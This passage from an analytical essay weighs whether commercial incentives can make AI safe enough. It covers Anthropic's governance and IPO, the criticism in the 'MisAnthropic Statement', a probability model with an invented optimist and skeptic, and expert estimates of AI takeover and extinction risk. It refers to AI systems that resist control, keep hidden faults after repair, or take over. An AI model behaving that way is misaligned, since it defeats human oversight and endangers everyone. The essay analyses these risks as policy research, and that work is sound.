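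Shareholders also have little power to insist on caution. An independent trust can elect a majority of Anthropic's board, while Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust, and that the trust looks like a good governance body but not one focused on AI safety. Sharma (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* that outside shareholders must hold at least 10% of certain voting shares for a year to enforce the trust agreement. At the offering's valuation, a stake that size could cost over $100 billion.

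Sharma, who works on AI standards, suggests that boards test a safety promise by asking who can stop a release, how the company would pay for a 90-day delay, and what happens to managers who ignore the rules. Anthropic has an answer to the first question. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' AI would be dangerous anyway, the board and the trust must both approve.

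Anthropic could probably afford the delay, too. EconoTimes puts its infrastructure commitments at $900.9 billion. Spread evenly over ten years, these would cost about $22 billion every 90 days, and the $131 billion the company had in October would cover them for well over a year even with no revenue. The main drawback of a pause is that Anthropic would fall behind its rivals.

### "Not a safe AI company"

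The day before the shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which ends by calling on people to reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". More than 1,000 people had signed it by November 24, including the Nobel Prize-winning economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Max Tegmark, who campaigns for AI safety, signed it, as did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

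The center made three charges, which Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, lists:

- Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement but presents it to investors as a core advantage.
- It weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy in February.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus supports the first charge, and the company's explanation of its new policy largely supports the second. The lobbying charge is harder to judge, because a company can oppose part of a bill without wanting less safety. The signers offer no new evidence about how dangerous Anthropic's models are, and they don't claim that rival companies are safer. Some signers, including xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, run AI companies themselves, so they may not be impartial.

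Amodei had already answered the main criticism in September by arguing that stopping would leave AI to authoritarian powers. EconoTimes reports that on the first day of trading, he promised that neither commercial nor political pressure would determine how fast Anthropic moves. That promise is hard to reconcile with the February policy, which Anthropic justified by citing what its competitors might do.

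The dispute matters for the market-sufficiency claim because a careful company is supposed to earn its reward through a reputation for safety. Buyers and investors can't inspect the company's precautions, so they have to rely on that reputation. If a company can weaken a costly commitment and keep its reputation, the market rewards looking safe more than being safe. Public criticism can correct this by making the reputation harder to keep. In November, the criticism had no obvious effect on demand for the shares, but it may still influence where engineers choose to work.

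## How probable the claim is, and under what conditions

The companies' record is too ambiguous to show whether commercial pressure will be enough, so anyone who wants a probability has to build it from smaller judgments. If alignment takes real effort, the market-sufficiency claim needs four conditions:

- c: fixing the faults that customers notice also fixes the dangerous ones
- b: companies buy enough of this work, although outsiders would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe
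- t: the work succeeds before anyone builds a system that could cause an unrecoverable catastrophe
- v: the remaining errors become visible while people can still correct them

The claim could also come true by another route. Alignment may be so easy that ordinary training produces safe systems and nobody has to make a special effort. If the probability of that is e, the probability of the whole claim is:

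P = e + (1 − e) × c × b × t × v

c, b, t and v are each conditional on alignment not being easy and on the earlier conditions holding. All five numbers depend on the level of risk that counts as safe enough, and e also has to allow for users who intend harm.

### Two invented cases

The optimist and the skeptic in this table are invented, and no measurement supports their numbers.

| | Optimist | Skeptic |
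|---|---|---|
| Alignment is easy (e) | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Repairs carry over (c) | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Companies buy enough (b) | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| It comes in time (t) | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Remaining errors show in time (v) | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| All four conditions hold | 15% | 0.18% |
| Whole claim (P) | 28% | 1.2% |

The optimist thinks each condition is more likely than not to hold, but gives the whole claim only slightly more than a one-in-four chance of being true. The easy route accounts for over half of that probability.

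About 85% of the skeptic's 1.2% comes from the easy route. If the skeptic doubled the probability of each of the four conditions, P would rise only to 3.9%, whereas raising e to 10% would raise P to 10%. Arguments about races and externalities can lower the product, but they can't bring P below e. The skeptic's figure therefore depends on being 99% confident that alignment isn't easy.

Some well-informed people doubt that making AI safe is easy. Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, expects people to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence if they build it without more robust alignment, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). His view carries some weight because he had long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe, as Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm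 Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) notes. But LeCun, who is just as eminent, isn't worried, and 1% is a very confident estimate when experts disagree this much.

If AI turns out to be easy to make safe, whether the market should get credit matters for some purposes and not others. A government deciding whether to regulate doesn't need to know why AI is safe. But commercial pressure deserves credit only if it removed a danger that would otherwise have remained. The optimist gives that a 13% chance, and the skeptic 0.2%. One test is whether a laboratory with no customers would have produced equally safe systems.

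### How the arithmetic can mislead

A long list of conditions can make almost anything look improbable. Someone who gives each of ten conditions an 80% chance and multiplies them gets 11%, and splitting the conditions further would lower the result unless the new ones got higher probabilities.

The same thing happens to arguments against the market. Krueger's argument has five steps, and someone who gave each of them 80% would get 33% for the whole argument. That doesn't give the market a 67% chance of being enough, because companies could also fail for reasons that Krueger didn't mention, and a fair estimate has to include those.

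Some of the market's conditions may also substitute for each other. If safety research is late, a visible accident might still persuade companies to wait for it. If the claim needs only one of t and v, and the two are independent, the optimist's total rises from 28% to 42% and the skeptic's from 1.2% to 2%.

The conditions also tend to hold or fail together. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be slow or fast, and each of the four conditions has a 90% chance of holding if progress is slow and a 30% chance if it is fast. Each condition then has a 60% chance overall. Multiplying the four 60% chances together gives 13%, but the correct chance that all four hold is 33%, the average of 66% if progress is slow and 1% if it is fast. The probability of each condition, given that the earlier ones hold, rises from 60% for the first to 75%, 84% and 88% for the others. People who judge each condition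 separately are likely to miss this increase.

This matters even more for the skeptic. If there is a 5% chance of a world in which each condition has a 90% chance, that world adds 3.3 percentage points to P, about 18 times the skeptic's whole product. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) gives one reason to take the slow world seriously. He compares self-improving AI to the attempt to make life from ordinary chemicals. Biologists have made many of the parts but can't get them to sustain one another, and AI systems likewise improve some of their own components but don't run the whole process alone. The comparison is weaker evidence about timing than about full autonomy, because AI can greatly speed up research that people still direct.

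Humanity's survival would be weak evidence for the claim, though people may credit the market for it. Suppose survival is almost certain if the claim is true and 80% likely if it is false. Someone who gave the claim a 28% chance should then raise that to only 33%. The increase should be even smaller if governments help, as they probably will. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which surveyed a panel of AI experts in May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Shortly after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models that were already on sale.

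### Published estimates and the questions they answer

The writer who distinguished the three default theses roughly estimated a 15% chance that default techniques are enough, a 30% chance that they aren't but the default market is, a 20% chance that neither is but default government is, and a 35% chance that the world needs something more unusual.

These figures can be read in two ways. They add up to 100%, which suggests that they are shares of all the possibilities. The market would then be enough in 15% + 30%, or 45%, of cases. But the wording suggests that they are conditional probabilities, which would lower that share to 15% + 0.85 × 30%, or 40.5%. Familiar government tools would then add only 12 percentage points, and the chance that the world needs something more unusual would be 48% instead of 35%.

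On either reading, this writer is more hopeful about the market than the invented optimist. But the estimate is for solving alignment, with no deadline or stated level of risk, so the writer might give a lower probability to the claim that market incentives are enough.

One commenter asked why adding the market should triple the chance of success, from 15% to 45%, when researchers already have a strong reason not to build something that kills them. The writer replied that this didn't follow from the numbers. The objection has some merit, but sales can pay for thousands of researchers and their computers, which a wish to survive can't do. Another commenter thought that regulation, not the market, gives companies a reason to make harmless products, and that regulation might be too slow if AI improved rapidly. They had more hope for default techniques, because an AI system that understands the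 world as people do might also share their morals.

Most other published figures are estimates of how likely a disaster is, not of whether markets can prevent it. AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the results of one question from the 2023 survey, which 1,321 researchers answered. The table compares these results with later estimates.

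| Who | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with no deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | The same outcome | More than half said at least 10% |
| 59 people at a summit on existential risk, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
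| Forecasting Research Institute experts, May–June 2026 | AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, at some point before 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills everyone within ten years | More than 10% |

None of these questions told people to assume that governments would not regulate AI, so a researcher who answered 5% may have been counting on strict regulation. The same survey series shows that many researchers doubt the world is doing enough about safety. Alexander notes that in 2024, 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority.

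Answers also depend on the question's wording and the audience. At a public event at Harvard, people answered a version of the 2023 question with the word "unimpeded" added. Their average answer beforehand was 50.5%, three times the researchers' average. The added word may have made the question closer to one about a world without regulation, but much of the difference could be because the audience had chosen to attend an event about the subject.

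Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how AI Impacts framed its survey question, and reports critics' view that attention to speculative disasters distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination. AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the survey's methods are. But even a perfect survey on this question wouldn't show what researchers think of markets.

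Hubinger gave his estimate while supporting Coxon's warning. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as adding that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". According to ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026), he called the risk from current models "low" but was worried about AI that might soon improve itself. His estimate excludes outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control. It applies to the world he expects, in which Anthropic is trying to prevent the disaster and governments may also act.

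A simple formula connects such estimates to the market-sufficiency claim. Suppose the risk is negligible if the claim is true and averages d if it is false. With markets alone, the total risk is then:

R = (1 − P) × d

If R is 10% and catastrophe is certain if the market fails, P is 90%. If the market's failure would carry only a 20% risk of catastrophe, P is 50%, and if it would carry a 10% risk, P is zero. Two people who agree on a 10% risk of catastrophe can therefore disagree completely about the market. Hubinger's estimate rules out only a very high P, assuming that government action wouldn't make the risk worse.

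An estimate that depends on how much effort people make is more useful here. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates the chance of an AI takeover under different levels of political will. The AI safety researcher Charbel Raphael presents a table that combines these estimates with the probability of each scenario:

| Scenario | Probability | Risk of takeover |
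|---|---|---|
| International cooperation allows about ten years of safety work | 5% | 7% |
| The American government secures one to three years | 10% | 13% |
| A leading company uses its lead of two to nine months | 25% | 20% |
| A small team inside a company works with limited computing power | 45% | 45% |
| Almost nobody makes a dedicated effort | 15% | 75% |

The total risk is 38%. It rises to 43% if we remove the two scenarios that need a government and keep the others in the same proportions. Of these figures, 43% is probably the closest to the risk under markets alone, although conscience as well as profit could lead a company to use its lead for safety. Even the 20% scenario carries far more risk than most people would call safe enough.

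Greenblatt has put the chance that a takeover leads to literal extinction at about 25%. By that estimate, a 38% risk of takeover means about a 10% risk of extinction, so someone who gives 38% for takeover and someone who gives 10% for extinction may hold nearly the same view.

Individual estimates range even more widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from below 0.01% for LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It attributes part of the range to differing definitions of doom and differing assumptions about how hard alignment is and how institutions will respond.

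### What would justify "almost certainly false"

P can't be higher than e plus the probability of the least likely condition. So the most direct way to show that the claim is almost certainly false is to show that alignment isn't easy and that one of the conditions almost certainly fails. Showing that all four conditions are doubtful is less convincing, because they may all hold in a favorable world.

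For a strict level of risk, the economics already comes close to doing this. In the earlier example, a company with $1 trillion at stake stopped spending on safety while a 1% risk remained. If society insists on a risk of one in a million, companies would have to spend far more than their own interests justify. A skeptic with that standard can be very confident that b fails, and then only has to defend a low e. Someone who would accept a 1% risk needs more evidence that b fails.

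That evidence could come from experiments on whether repairs carry over. To move from 28% to 1%, the optimist would need evidence about 38 times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. Suppose repairs left hidden faults untouched in a capable model, and this result was three times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. Three independent results like this wouldn't be enough (3³ = 27), but four would (3⁴ = 81). Tests that used the same method on similar models wouldn't be independent. Evidence against the easy route would have to show that careful ordinary training keeps producing models that resist control, at several companies and over several generations. METR's finding that Anthropic couldn't confidently rule out dangerous faults doesn't show that.

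Gold (2026) objects to such probabilities altogether in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*. Gold, who builds computing infrastructure for AI, points out that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no established field has a record of predicting one. The public may therefore mistake Hubinger's 10% for an expert measurement. This is a good reason to distrust precise figures, but "almost certainly false" is also a probability estimate, and a more demanding one. Someone who calls a hundred such claims almost certainly false should be wrong about roughly one of them, and nobody has a record of such accuracy on questions like this.

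### What a meaningful probability means for a decision

A 28% chance that markets are enough may be meaningful, but it is too low to justify relying on them. Few people would board a plane with even a 10% chance of crashing. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), most of the national security experts surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey.

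The less a law would cost, the higher P must be to justify leaving the market alone. Suppose that if the market fails, there is a 10% risk of everyone dying, and that a law would cut that risk to 9%. If avoiding a 1% risk of death is again worth $100,000 a person, the law is worth $800 trillion × (1 − P), or $80 trillion at a P of 90%. A law that cost $10 trillion would be worth passing unless P was above 98.75%.

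The answer changes if the law could do harm, for example by moving development to less careful countries. Suppose the law would add 0.2 percentage points of risk whenever the market would have been enough. It would raise the total risk if P was above 83%. Defenders of the market can therefore make a stronger case by showing that a particular law would do harm than by arguing that P is 28% instead of 1%.

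In this calculation, the skeptic values the same law only 37% more than the optimist does, because both think the market will probably fail. They may still prefer different remedies. For the optimist, better liability law that raised b from 0.6 to 0.9 would lift P from 28% to 34%. Even raising b from 0.2 to 0.9 would lift the skeptic's P only from 1.2% to 1.8%, since the other conditions would still probably fail. The skeptic therefore has more reason to look for remedies that don't depend on the market, such as an agreement to slow down.

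Another writer on the default theses sees a low but not negligible probability that commercial incentives are enough, and about the same probability that only drastic limits on AI development would work. The writer recommends planning mainly for the cases in between, where extra effort is necessary and can succeed, even though their probability is a little below 50%. If alignment is easy, the extra effort wastes some money, and if it is nearly impossible, the effort probably fails anyway. The advice is sensible for choosing research, but a government also has to consider that the same years of work could be too few if the harder case is true.
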